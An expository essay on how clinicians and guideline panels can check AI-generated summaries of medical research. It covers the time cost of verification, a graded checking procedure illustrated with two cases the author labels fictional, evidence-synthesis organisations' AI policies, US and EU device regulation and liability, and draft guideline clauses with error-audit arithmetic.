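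No clinician needs to appraise all of these trials, because none treats every disease. If 1% of trials bear on a doctor's work, that doctor would have about ten to appraise each week, which would take nearly five hours. This is still more time than most clinicians spend on journals, so they need some kind of filter. Daniel Parente, who led the early test of ChatGPT-3.5 on 140 abstracts, recommends using AI as the filter in KU Medical Center's *Study shows artificial intelligence can help physicians stay up to date*, though the model he tested was poor at judging whether an article was relevant to a given specialty. A doctor with a question about one patient may need only one or two trials.

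A stronger objection is that doctors have too little time during a working day. According to *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform*, clinicians have between 0.4 and 0.8 questions per patient and leave about two-thirds of them unanswered. A doctor who sees 20 patients would therefore have 8 to 16 questions, and spending ten minutes on each would take 80 to 160 minutes. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) note in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* that the average primary care consultation lasts less than five minutes in 18 countries with about half the world's population.

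The researchers also tested how hurrying affects the answers. They gave 109 people, 85 of them final-year medical students, 16 clinical questions to answer from memory and then again with a literature search limited to three, six or nine minutes. When participants felt little time pressure, searching raised their share of correct answers from 36% to 65%. When they felt high pressure, the share rose only from 31% to 41%, and they more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers grouped the answers by how rushed participants said they felt, and a hard question can both make people feel rushed and lead them to a wrong answer. The true effect of hurrying may therefore be smaller, but a hasty literature search doesn't guarantee a better decision.

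Readers also make mistakes when they have time. Trained raters often disagree about risk of bias. *Critical appraisal skills training for health care professionals*, a 2004 trial, cites a survey in which only about a third of family doctors said they understood key appraisal terms well enough to explain them. Wu and colleagues reject delegating appraisal to models partly because models matched Cochrane's experts on only 57% to 70% of judgments about individual domains. To show that clinicians would do better, they would need to measure how often clinicians match those experts on the same judgments.

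Critics of AI summaries often compare them with a careful reading that would never have taken place. *Assessing How Healthcare Providers Find Information Regarding the Benefits and Harms* surveyed 124 clinicians at one US center, and only a third reported doing traditional critical appraisal. In *Attitude and behaviour of Dutch Otorhinolaryngologists to Evidence Based Medicine*, 34 ear, nose and throat doctors had searched the literature in the previous two weeks, and one of them (3%) always read the whole article. If the alternative is reading an abstract or nothing, an AI answer with occasional errors may well be an improvement. But a doctor who looks nothing up usually continues with standard treatment, which can be safer than following a confident but wrong answer.

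### Leaving appraisal to review teams

Some founders of the evidence-based movement take a position between these two. Tikkinen and Guyatt (2021), in *Understanding of research results, evidence summaries and their applicability*, argue that medical schools should teach students to understand results and apply summaries, and that critical appraisal is not a core skill. Gordon Guyatt helped start the movement by teaching every resident in his hospital program to appraise studies. In a later set of lecture slides, he says that very few clinicians read methods and results, yet many provide good basic evidence-based care, and only a few provide the most advanced kind. The slides give no data for this, but it is a notable concession given his earlier teaching.

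Doctors relied on summaries prepared by others before chatbots existed. In *Having the evidence in your hand is just a start*, Barton (2001) wrote that having every clinician search and appraise the literature had "proved too difficult", and that 72% of British general practitioners often used such summaries. Barton edited one of them, *Clinical Evidence*. A family doctor quoted in *A real-world approach to Evidence-Based Medicine in general practice* thought evidence-based medicine depended on well-funded independent reviewers, because for a doctor in practice "the time just isn't going to be there".

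Some evidence suggests that this division of labor works. In *Clinical questions in primary care*, Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues (2022) collected 206 questions from 31 doctors at two Lisbon practices and searched for the answers themselves. They answered 187 from clinical summaries such as UpToDate, in a median of 3.5 minutes, and only one from a primary study. The result is not decisive, because they turned to primary studies only after every other source had failed, and 132 of the questions asked for general knowledge instead of help with a specific decision. Outside assessors judged whether the answers were useful, but not whether they were correct.

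Reviews help least with new research. According to *The automation of relevant trial registration screening for systematic review updates*, a trial takes a median of 1.5 years to enter its first systematic review, even in fields that produce reviews often. The average review takes 881 hours of work, and reviewers update only about a third of their reviews within two years. Most updates barely change the conclusion, so an old review is often still right. But a clinician who wants to act on a trial published last month has no review of it to consult, and a striking first result is a poor guide. *Retrieval augmented scientific claim verification* cites a study by Ioannidis which found that, for nearly a third of highly cited clinical studies, later research either contradicted the claims or found them overstated.

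With an AI answer, software also stands between the review team and the clinician, a step Barton didn't have to consider. In *Clinically meaningful evidence in the age of AI*, Post, Connor and colleagues (2026), including Guyatt, call for expert oversight of AI output. The article is on the website of Wolters Kluwer, which sells UpToDate, and it promotes the company's own AI product as clinician-reviewed. Such oversight would help, but a customer can't easily tell how much of a particular answer an expert has seen.

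The clinician still has two tasks, verifying that the answer reports its source correctly and deciding whether the result applies. Wu and colleagues' list of steps that nobody should delegate is close to the second task. It includes judging whether the trials' patients resemble the clinician's patient, resolving conflicts between guidelines, and weighing the patient's values and local resources. They also want people to assess study quality, but a review team can do that once for everybody. In practice, then, the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

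### The cost of checking

Whether checking a summary against the study is worth the time depends partly on how many checks it takes to prevent one wrong decision. Let p be the probability that a summary is wrong in a way that would change the decision, and d the probability that a check catches the error. Each check then prevents a wrong decision with probability p × d, so preventing one takes 1/(p × d) checks on average. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured p or d for AI summaries of research.

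| Chance of a decision-changing error (p) | Type of check | Share of errors caught (d) | Checks per error averted | Clinician time per error averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 minutes | 80% | 25 | About 4 hours |
| 1% | 10 minutes | 80% | 125 | About 21 hours |
| 5% | 2 minutes | 50% | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 1% | 2 minutes | 50% | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The two-minute check averts more errors per minute, but it misses half of them. When p is 5%, doing the ten-minute check instead takes 8 more minutes each time and averts one more error in every 67 checks. Averting each additional error therefore takes about 9 hours, which is easily justified when the decision is about an operation but far too long when it is about a skin cream.

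To include severity, a clinician can ask how many hours of work it would be reasonable to spend to prevent one such mistake. If the answer is T hours and a check takes t hours, the check is worthwhile when t/(p × d) is less than T, or equivalently when p is greater than t/(d × T). For a ten-minute check that catches 80% of errors, the thresholds are:

- 1 hour, for a mistake such as a wasted week on a harmless cream: check if p is above 21%.
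- 10 hours, for an avoidable return visit and a few weeks of unpleasant side effects: check if p is above 2.1%.
- 100 hours, for permanent disability: check if p is above 0.2%.

The severity of an error therefore matters at least as much as the error rate. A tool that is wrong in 1% of cases is accurate enough to use unchecked for the first two kinds of decision but not the third.

Clinicians can't simply use measured error rates as p, because many errors don't change any decision. One clinician also can't learn p quickly from experience. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 checks without a serious error, or 50 hours at ten minutes each, though a hospital department could share the work.

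Checks can also do harm. In van der Vegt and colleagues' experiment, some participants switched from right to wrong answers. If a hurried reader wrongly abandons 2% of correct answers, the net benefit per check is p × d − (1 − p) × 2%. With p at 5% and d at 80%, this is 4% − 1.9%, or 2.1%, so the time needed to avert each error nearly doubles, to about 8 hours. With p at 1%, the net benefit is negative, and checking causes more wrong decisions than it prevents. A clinician who finds an apparent mistake should therefore confirm it before changing the treatment.

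### A graded procedure

This suggests matching the effort to the decision. The following procedure is untested, and its levels come from the arguments and arithmetic above.

1. Accept the answer if no trigger in the table applies and a mistake would be minor and reversible.
2. Do a source check if a mistake would matter but one passage can settle whether the claim is right.
3. Read the full study if the decision depends on that study or on who took part in it. The eligibility criteria, flow diagram, main result and harms come first, and the registry record is worth opening if the main outcome looks odd.
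4. Seek a systematic review or a specialist if studies conflict, if no study fits the patient, or if the clinician can't judge the paper.

| Trigger | Reason for more care | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible treatment | Nobody can undo a mistake | Systematic review or specialist |
| Dose | A wrong figure can look exactly like a right one | Source check against the official label or hospital drug reference |
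| Unfamiliar specialty | The clinician is less likely to notice an error | Source check against a current guideline, or a specialist if the harm could be serious |
| Single new trial | No review covers it, and later trials may contradict it | Full study |
| Conflict with a guideline | The guideline may be out of date, or the answer may be wrong | Full study and the guideline's stated reasons, then a systematic review |
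| Atypical patient | Investigators may have excluded such people | Eligibility criteria in the full study, then a specialist if they exclude the patient |

A new trial or an unusual patient raises p, and an irreversible treatment raises the harm. An unfamiliar specialty lowers d, because the clinician may read the paper and still miss the problem. In that case, more reading is often the wrong remedy, and a phone call to someone in the specialty may be quicker and safer. When several of these triggers apply, the clinician should follow the most demanding one.

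A model can help spot an atypical patient. Wu and colleagues suggest using AI to identify where evidence is lacking. Their example is eye screening in diabetes, where guidelines firmly support regular examinations, but there is much less evidence on the best interval for patients with early, stable eye disease who take newer drugs. A clinician could ask an AI answer tool which parts of its advice lack support from studies of similar patients. Any gap in the answer is a reason to move up a level, but the clinician should still look at the eligibility criteria if the tool finds none.

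The nearest published parallel comes from medical education. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) announced a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, co-written by Christy Boscardin, on supervising trainees who use AI. According to HealthManagement.org's account, *educational strategies for supervision of ai use*, trainees should divide the work with the AI on high-risk or uncertain tasks and make the critical decisions themselves, but can work with it throughout well-defined, low-risk tasks. This advice also matches control to risk, but it is for teachers and doesn't show that patients do better.

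A department that adopts the graded procedure could easily test part of it by having a colleague check a random sample of the answers that clinicians accepted. If the sample contained serious errors, the triggers would be too lax.

### A low-stakes case

The two cases here are fictional, including the AI answers and the studies they cite. A healthy man of 35 has had low back pain for three days after moving furniture. His family doctor has examined him and found nothing worrying. The man asks whether a heat wrap is worth buying, and an AI answer tool replies that heat may slightly reduce pain over the first few days, citing a systematic review.

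The doctor sees this problem every week, and the answer agrees with the guideline she uses. If it is wrong, the man loses the price of a heat wrap. Even if p were 5%, preventing one wasted purchase would take about 4 hours of ten-minute checks on questions like this. She accepts the answer and asks him to come back if the pain gets worse.

If diabetes had left the man with numb skin, however, he might burn himself without noticing, so the doctor would need to find out whether the trials included anyone like him. If he had weak legs or trouble passing urine, he would need urgent assessment, and the question about heat would be irrelevant.

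### A high-stakes case

The second case adapts one of van der Vegt and colleagues' questions. A man in hospital had a heart attack two days ago and is threatening to discharge himself, probably because of nicotine withdrawal. He wants to stop smoking and asks for nicotine replacement. The tool's answer is "Nicotine replacement is safe in patients with heart disease [3]."

He is an atypical patient, because trial participants with heart disease may have been stable for years. The doctor also has to choose a dose. He could leave within the hour, so she opens reference 3 and asks a colleague to call the cardiologist. The paper's investigators enrolled outpatients with stable disease and excluded anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous two weeks, so it supports the claim for other patients but not for him.

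A quick search outside the tool finds a study of 600 smokers who had just had a heart attack. Within a month, 6 of the 300 given patches had died, compared with 7 of the 300 without patches. An AI summary could accurately report "no increase in deaths". The doctor calculates that the death rate was 0.3 percentage points lower with the patch, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher, so the study is compatible with two extra deaths per 100 patients. Staff also chose who got a patch, and may have picked the healthier patients.

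On this evidence alone, the doctor might hesitate. But if the man leaves, he will probably smoke, taking in carbon monoxide as well as nicotine, with nobody monitoring his heart. The cardiologist recommends a patch while he stays on the ward, and the doctor checks the starting dose in the hospital's drug reference. The expert answer to the original question in Van der Vegt and colleagues was also yes. The tool's advice was right, but the doctor can now tell the patient that the evidence for using a patch so soon after a heart attack is limited, and she has a good reason to keep him on a monitor.

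## Writing limits on AI into clinical guidelines

A clinician who follows the graded procedure decides alone how thoroughly to check each answer. A guideline panel can settle some of those decisions in advance for its users, and it can also limit the AI it uses in its own work. These two jobs need different rules. A review team that screens studies with a model has months to notice a mistake, but one it misses can affect every patient treated under the guideline. A clinician reading an AI summary may have two minutes, and a mistake usually affects one patient.

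Since 2024, organizations that produce reviews have written fairly detailed rules for their own use of AI. Rules for AI summaries in patient care are less detailed, and many come from medical device laws.

### Rules for preparing reviews and guidelines

In November 2025, four organizations that publish systematic reviews issued a joint statement in four journals at once. They were Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the Australian institute JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, give six messages:

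1. Authors are responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI and compliance with legal and ethical standards.
2. The four organizations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for everyone who makes, tests or uses such tools.
3. Authors can use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity.
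4. People should oversee the use of AI.
5. Authors should fully report any AI that makes or suggests judgments.
6. Developers should follow RAISE and publish enough about their tools for others to judge them.

JBI's *Global evidence leaders mandate responsible AI use* calls these "six mandates", though they mostly use "can" and "should". An editor could presumably still reject a review whose authors ignored them.

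The third message requires the most from authors, who have to show that the tool is methodologically sound, doesn't undermine the conclusions, and suits their particular review. Published evaluations or justified use in a similar review can count as evidence. If neither is convincing, the authors may need to pilot the tool on their own material. How much evidence they need depends on who will use the review and how much an error in its findings would matter.

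Authors must then report the tool's name, version and date of use, the stages it affected, the justification, any interests they have in it, and its limitations. This applies to AI that suggests which studies are eligible, extracts data, rates risk of bias or certainty, combines results, or drafts text on the strength of the evidence. Correcting spelling generally doesn't count. The decision belongs in the protocol, which the team writes before it starts. For a review of the heart failure tablet, an invented entry might read:

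> We will use ScreenTool 3.2 as a second reader of titles and abstracts. In a pilot on 500 abstracts from this review, it kept all 24 studies that two people had kept. We did not test it on abstracts translated from other languages.

RAISE goes into more detail. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the team began with a survey that drew 164 responses, posted a first version in September 2024, and expanded it to three papers in summer 2025. They have revised the papers twice since then, most recently in April 2026. The US National Academies is updating its standards for systematic reviews, and its *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) lists a session that covered the new version, so RAISE could influence American guideline panels too.

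The third RAISE paper contains a "responsible handover framework", a set of questions about a tool's purpose, training and test data, validation, usability, licenses and documentation. Cochrane's *Right tool, right job* lists reasons to stop at any point, such as no published validation in a relevant setting, performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies, or outputs that nobody can audit. For every tool based on a large language model, the current advice is to "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers must either check the outputs or test the tool within their own review.

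Which of these applies depends on the task. The categories below come from RAISE, and the examples come from Thomas and Hair and from Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. Nested Knowledge sells review software and warns that the guide gives only its own interpretation.

| Category | What reviewers must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Disclose the tool with a brief justification | Rule-based software for meta-analysis |
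| Human verification | Check and correct the outputs | Drafting text, translating a search from one database to another |
| Validation within the review | Show that the tool works on this review's own material | Screening, data extraction, risk of bias |
| Exploratory and supplementary | Add it to the usual process without replacing anything | AI search |
| Not acceptable | Do not use it | A language model combining numerical results across studies |

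Thomas and Hair explain the last row by writing that "Summarisation is not synthesis." Nested Knowledge explains that a synthesis requires considering whether the studies can validly be combined and testing how robust the result is, and a model that summarizes text does neither. The same guide reports that RAISE also advises against AI summaries of findings across several studies. Yet an AI answer tool writes such a summary each time it turns ten papers into a paragraph, so clinicians rely dozens of times a month on a kind of output that professional reviewers are told to avoid. A clinician wants a quick orientation while a reviewer is producing the reference text, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the clinician may well treat the paragraph as a synthesis.

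NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to provide, is more cautious. *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* (NICE, 2024) covers only evidence considered by NICE's evaluation programs, which comes largely from manufacturers and academic assessment groups. Under this position, organizations may use AI only when it has demonstrable value. If a more explainable method might do the job, they should present that first. They should discuss their plans with NICE, declare and explain the AI they use, validate it, and remain accountable for everything they submit. They also have to show how they protected the system against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

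NICE singles out estimating how much better one treatment is than another as a higher-risk use of AI, and says organizations should check such estimates against other methods and the available clinical evidence. For systematic reviews, NICE's *How this position statement was developed* describes AI as better established for searching and screening than for extracting data or writing code for a meta-analysis, but endorses none of these uses. The position statement is older than almost every model clinicians now use. NICE's research unit, the HTA Lab, has since set out early best practices for generative AI, which NICE intends to add to the statement.

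The Guidelines International Network (GIN), which connects more than 100 organizations that develop guidelines, is the only one of these bodies to address guideline panels directly. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines International Network*, propose eight principles: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. The principles don't include detailed instructions for particular tools. Under the transparency principle, quoted in *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist*, panels should document all AI tools, data sources and methods and make them understandable to users "as much as possible". The group did not focus on AI tools in clinical practice, as it explains in the article's introduction, which an Italian site reposted as *Attenzione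 all'intelligenza artificiale in medicina* (2025).

GIN's newer checklist is more practical. Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, list 49 items. Panels should include AI experts, train members in the tools' limits, agree beforehand how to resolve disputes over AI outputs, and disclose financial and patent interests in AI products. The disclosure item is relevant to the checklist itself, because one author works for Evidence Prime, which makes the review software Laser AI.

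Writing the checklist was also a small test of human oversight. In February 2024, the group asked ChatGPT for suitable items and got 149. They deleted 117, mostly because these were unrelated to using AI in guidelines, reworded 19, and kept 13 unchanged. They then added 17 of their own. The group has applied the checklist retrospectively to one guideline, on hay fever and similar allergies, but when they published it, no panel had used it from the start of a guideline's development.

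### What counts as human oversight

| Source | Permits | Requires | Leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemyng and colleagues (joint statement) | Any use that authors can justify | Justification, reporting, human oversight | How good a tool must be, and what an overseer does |
| RAISE, as described by Cochrane | Uses in four of its five categories | Checking outputs or testing the tool within the review | The level of performance that passes such a test |
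| NICE | Uses with demonstrable value | Declaration, validation, "augmentation, not replacement" of people | How much a person must check |
| Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (GIN principles) | Use at any stage of a guideline | Eight principles, applied flexibly | Which tasks people must do themselves |

Almost everyone agrees that people should stay involved, although involvement can mean very different things. King's College London's *Searching for Systematic Reviews & Evidence Synthesis* quotes a 2025 review by Clark and colleagues, which concluded that current evidence does not support generative AI in this work "without human involvement or oversight".

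Cochrane interprets human oversight loosely. A team meets the expectation if it takes responsibility for its review, shows that the tool won't compromise it and reports the tool fully. Oversight in this sense is a deliberate, justified decision to use AI. If the team has tested the tool instead of checking its outputs, nobody has to look at each decision. In the training session *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz use the example of a review on climate change and health that will inform national policy. The tool can make the screening decisions itself if it performs well enough, flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. A later slide reads "AI should be a companion, not a replacement", which is hard to reconcile with that example. NICE asks for "a capable and informed human in the loop", but doesn't specify what this person has to do.

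The differences matter in practice. Suppose a search for the heart failure tablet returns 4,000 abstracts, 20 of them eligible, and the model wrongly discards one. A team could supervise the model in at least four ways:

- The team approves the tool and lets it work. Nobody looks for the missing study, so it stays missing.
- One person rereads a random tenth of the discarded abstracts. The missing study has a 10% chance of being among them.
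- One person looks at every abstract with the model's verdict beside it. This should catch more, but automation bias may lead the reader to accept the wrong verdict.
- One person screens every abstract without seeing the model's verdicts, and the team compares the two lists. Lone screeners miss about 13% of eligible studies, so this reader would have roughly an 87% chance of rescuing the study.

A team could call any of these human oversight in a published review. The first may be adequate for a tool with a long record on similar reviews, and the last takes the most work. A guideline should therefore specify the kind of oversight each task needs.

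The case for close checking is stronger for appraisal and certainty ratings. In January, Guyatt (2026) wrote in *GRADE Meets AI* that none of the AI tools for screening studies, extracting data, or assessing risk of bias or certainty was yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use, though he is optimistic about their potential.

### The US condition of independent review

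For AI summaries in patient care, the main legal question in the United States is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, which can include patient records, published studies and guidelines.
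3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. To meet the fourth, developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it covers, how it reaches its recommendations, what data support it, and what relevant information is missing. The agency doesn't consider the condition met when a decision is so urgent that the clinician has no time to review this information.

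The revision also loosened the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. In the 2022 version, the FDA warned that people may be more prone to automation bias when software offers one answer instead of several. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

An AI answer tool that cites its sources seems well suited to the fourth condition, because users can click through to the basis for each statement. Whether a given product qualifies depends on all its functions and on how the company markets it.

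Safety depends on whether clinicians actually review the basis for the AI's advice, but the condition concerns only whether they can. Physicians in the Lahore trial by Qazi and colleagues could review the AI's advice, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Checking the 33 or so references in a typical OpenEvidence answer would take over an hour.

A second weakness is that the basis shown to clinicians includes only what the software retrieved. If the software had missed the COURAGE trial, a clinician in 2008 could have checked every reference in an answer about stents without learning that the trial existed. The references also can't show why the software chose those papers, or why the model wrote "reduces" instead of "reduced".

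In the condition's defense, it excludes products that give a verdict without reasons, and a regulator can inspect a product's design far more easily than the behavior of 700,000 users. Textbook publishers have never had to prove that doctors look up the footnotes. If the FDA regulated every literature tool as a device, developers might also update their tools less often, leaving clinicians with older evidence. However, exempt software doesn't go through FDA review, so a hospital would be wrong to treat the exemption as a sign that a tool is safe.

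A guideline panel could apply a stricter version of the same idea by asking whether a clinician has time to check the decisive claim before making the decision. An answer that quoted the key sentence from the trial alongside the eligibility criteria would pass, while one with 33 bare references would probably fail. Hospitals could also plant an occasional error in a training version of the tool and record how many clinicians notice.

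### The European position

The European Union draws the line differently. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Official EU guidance excludes software that only provides scientific literature or generic treatment pathways, because such software isn't aimed at an individual patient. Software that gives information used to make decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale.

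An AI answer tool can fall on either side of this line, because a chat window accepts both literature questions ("What did trials of the tablet find?") and requests for advice about one patient ("My patient is 78 with severe kidney disease, so should he take the tablet?"). The legal test is the purpose the manufacturer states in its labeling and advertising, so a company can't settle the matter with a disclaimer if it promotes the tool for treatment decisions. European law has no general exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its answers.

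The EU's AI Act adds further requirements for medical devices that contain AI and need an outside assessment. It classes them as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems are being phased in. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are more specific than anything in the joint statement or NICE's position, but they too concern what an overseer is able to do. They also don't apply to a tool that qualifies only as a source of literature. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules and changing how the AI Act applies to devices, so a panel should check the current text before citing either law.

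### Professional guidance and liability

Professional bodies mostly put the responsibility on the clinician. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license and discipline US doctors, advised that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The physician should be able to give a reason for following or rejecting them. The American College of Physicians said that same year that AI should complement physicians' decisions, not replace them. Neither organization specified how many references a physician should open.

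*FUTURE-AI* (2025), a framework by 117 experts from 50 countries, offers guidance on developing and deploying trustworthy AI in healthcare. It covers all kinds of AI tools, so it is more useful to a hospital choosing a product than to a doctor reading an AI summary.

If a patient is harmed, a US court will usually ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. An AI recommendation doesn't excuse a careless decision, but a doctor who followed one isn't automatically negligent. Courts have had few chances to apply this test to cases involving chatbots. A hospital may share the blame if it chose a poor tool or ignored reports of errors. Claims against the developer are harder to predict, partly because US courts have disagreed on whether software counts as a product under product liability law.

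EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so fault-based claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national law.

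In the United States, letting clinicians independently review the basis for a software recommendation helps the developer avoid device regulation. It also helps the developer argue that the clinician should have caught a mistake. Clinicians are then responsible for a check they seldom have time to make. A guideline can make this worse, because lawyers use guidelines as evidence of what a careful doctor does. If a panel writes that clinicians "must read every cited study", almost nobody will comply, and a doctor who is sued will probably have broken the rule. Panels should include only duties that a clinician can fulfill on a busy day.

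### Model clauses

The seven clauses below are untested drafts. They use "must" for the panel, which can bind itself, and "should" for clinicians, whom a guideline can only advise, though a hospital could adopt the same wording as policy.

> **Clause 1. Permitted tasks.** The panel may use AI to suggest search terms, to screen abstracts as a second reader, to extract data that a person then checks, and to draft plain-language text. Clinicians may use AI to find studies and get an overview of a subject. They may rely on an AI answer without further checks when a mistake would be minor and reversible and no condition in clause 3 applies.

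A complete ban would be unrealistic because so many clinicians already use these tools. It would also encourage people to hide their use and lose the benefit of good answers. Any list of permitted tasks will soon go out of date, so it belongs in an appendix that the panel can revise every six months without reopening the guideline.

> Clause 2, tasks reserved for people. Panel members must make the final judgments on risk of bias and certainty of evidence, and must write and vote on the recommendations. The treating clinician should decide, with the patient, whether the evidence applies.

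Few people will dispute reserving the vote and the decision with the patient for humans, because both depend on values. Reserving risk-of-bias ratings is harder to defend. Trained raters agree with each other so poorly that a critic could say the clause protects a ritual. The best answer is that a named person can explain a rating, listen to a challenge and change the rating, and that no model has yet been shown to identify the worst trials reliably. If a tool outperformed people at finding flaws that researchers had planted in trial reports, the panel should reconsider this part of the clause.

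> **Clause 3. Mandatory full text.** The panel must read the full report of any study that could change the direction or strength of a recommendation, and must print the trials' main exclusions beside each recommendation. Clinicians should open the full study, starting with the eligibility criteria, before they act on a single new trial, depart from this guideline because of an AI answer, or treat a patient the trials may have excluded. They should consult a systematic review or a specialist before an irreversible treatment.

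This turns the main triggers of the graded procedure into rules, because these are the cases where a summary is most likely to mislead or a mistake would do the most harm. Doctors will object that they lack time and often can't get past the paywall. The panel can partly address this by doing some of the work once for everyone. If the recommendation on the tablet included the line "Trials excluded people with severe kidney disease", the 78-year-old man's doctor would have the decisive fact without having to look anything up. When doctors can't get the full text, they should treat the question as unanswered and ask a specialist.

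> **Clause 4 (independent second reading)** For each study covered by the panel's duty in clause 3, one member must record the main result, harms and exclusions before seeing any AI output on that study. The AI must not be given the member's notes. A second member must compare the first member's record with the AI's and settle any differences by checking the paper.

The first reader and the AI must each work without access to the other's output. A reader who has seen the summary tends to look for what it mentions, and in Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list of diagnoses was far more likely to contain the physician's own when the AI had been given them first. Physicians in the same trial did at least as well when the AI went first, which is an argument against the separation, but that AI was usually right. The first reading adds work, but at 40 minutes per trial, the five trials of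 the tablet would take less than three and a half hours. Separate records also let the panel count how often the AI is wrong, which it can't do if the first reader has only edited the AI's text.

> **Clause 5 (Disclosure).** The panel must publish the name and version of each AI tool, when it was used and for which tasks, the prompts, the share of outputs that people checked, the number they corrected, and any interests members have in the product. Clinicians should note in the record when an AI answer led them to depart from this guideline, and name the study they checked.

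Most of this follows the joint statement, but the share checked and the number corrected are additions. They distinguish a panel that read the outputs from one that only approved the tool. Figures such as "We checked all 210 extracted values and corrected 9" also make it harder for disclosures to turn into boilerplate, as skeptics will say they do. Clinicians may worry that a note about AI will be used against them in court, but the clause requires one only when they depart from the guideline, and a careful doctor would write down the reason for that anyway.

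> **Clause 6, error audit.** Before anyone relies on a tool's summaries without checking them, a person who did not write or use them must compare at least 95 randomly chosen summaries with the full papers. If the audit finds more than one serious error, meaning an error that could change a treatment or a recommendation, users must check every summary until the tool passes a new audit.

The number comes from a short calculation. If a share p of summaries contain a serious error, the chance that n random summaries are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

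(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 60 clean summaries, the bound is 3/60, or 5%, and with 300 it is 1%. A true rate above the bound would rarely produce such a clean sample, but the true rate could be far below it. In the invented protocol entry, the tool kept all 24 eligible studies, which is still compatible with a tool that loses about one eligible study in eight.

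If the audit finds errors, the 3 becomes a larger number:

| Serious errors found | Upper bound | With 60 summaries | With 300 summaries | Summaries needed to exclude 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 5.0% | 1.0% | 60 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 7.9% | 1.6% | 95 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 10.5% | 2.1% | 126 |

Requiring 60 error-free summaries would be simpler than allowing one error in 95 summaries, but it would reject too many good tools. A tool with a 1% error rate has only a 55% chance of producing 60 error-free summaries in a row, but a 75% chance of making at most one error in 95. A tool with a 5% error rate has a less than 5% chance of passing either test.

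These figures assume that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, each bound rises by a quarter, so 60 clean summaries exclude error rates above about 6% instead of 5%. The sample must also come from the questions that clinicians ask, since 60 clean summaries about blood pressure reveal little about the tool's accuracy on rare cancers. If a team repeats a failed audit until the tool passes, the pass is unreliable, because each repeat gives a tool with a 5% error rate another chance to pass by luck.

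Some readers will probably object to the labor. At ten minutes each, 95 checks take about 16 hours, which is manageable for a department but not for one clinician. Stricter limits soon become impractical. For a mistake that could cause permanent disability, the threshold for checking was an error rate of 0.2%. To rule out that rate, an auditor would have to check 1,500 summaries without finding an error, which would take 250 hours. An audit can therefore support unchecked use for minor decisions, but clause 3 has to stay in force for the most serious ones, however well the tool performs.

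Another objection is that 5% is arbitrary, which is true. Cochrane acknowledges that the field has not agreed on what is "good enough". Under the stopping rules in its own trial of AI tools, a tool stays in if its confidence interval includes the 95% target. A screening tool that found 18 of 20 eligible studies would stay in, because its interval runs from about 68% to 99%. This is sensible in a study meant to learn more about the tool, but a panel deciding whether to rely on one should look at the lower end of the interval.

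> **Clause 7. Retesting after a change.** Audit results expire after 12 months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model, the search method or the standing instructions. Users must then check every summary until the tool passes a new audit. The panel must not use a tool whose vendor won't disclose such changes.

A new version of a model can be better overall but worse at summarizing clinical evidence. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, several newer models made broader claims than older ones, which an audit of the older versions would not have revealed. A serious objection to requiring a new audit for each version is that vendors change their products so often that the audit might never be finished. If 25 clinicians each checked one summary a month, they would need a year to check 300, and the model would probably have changed by then.

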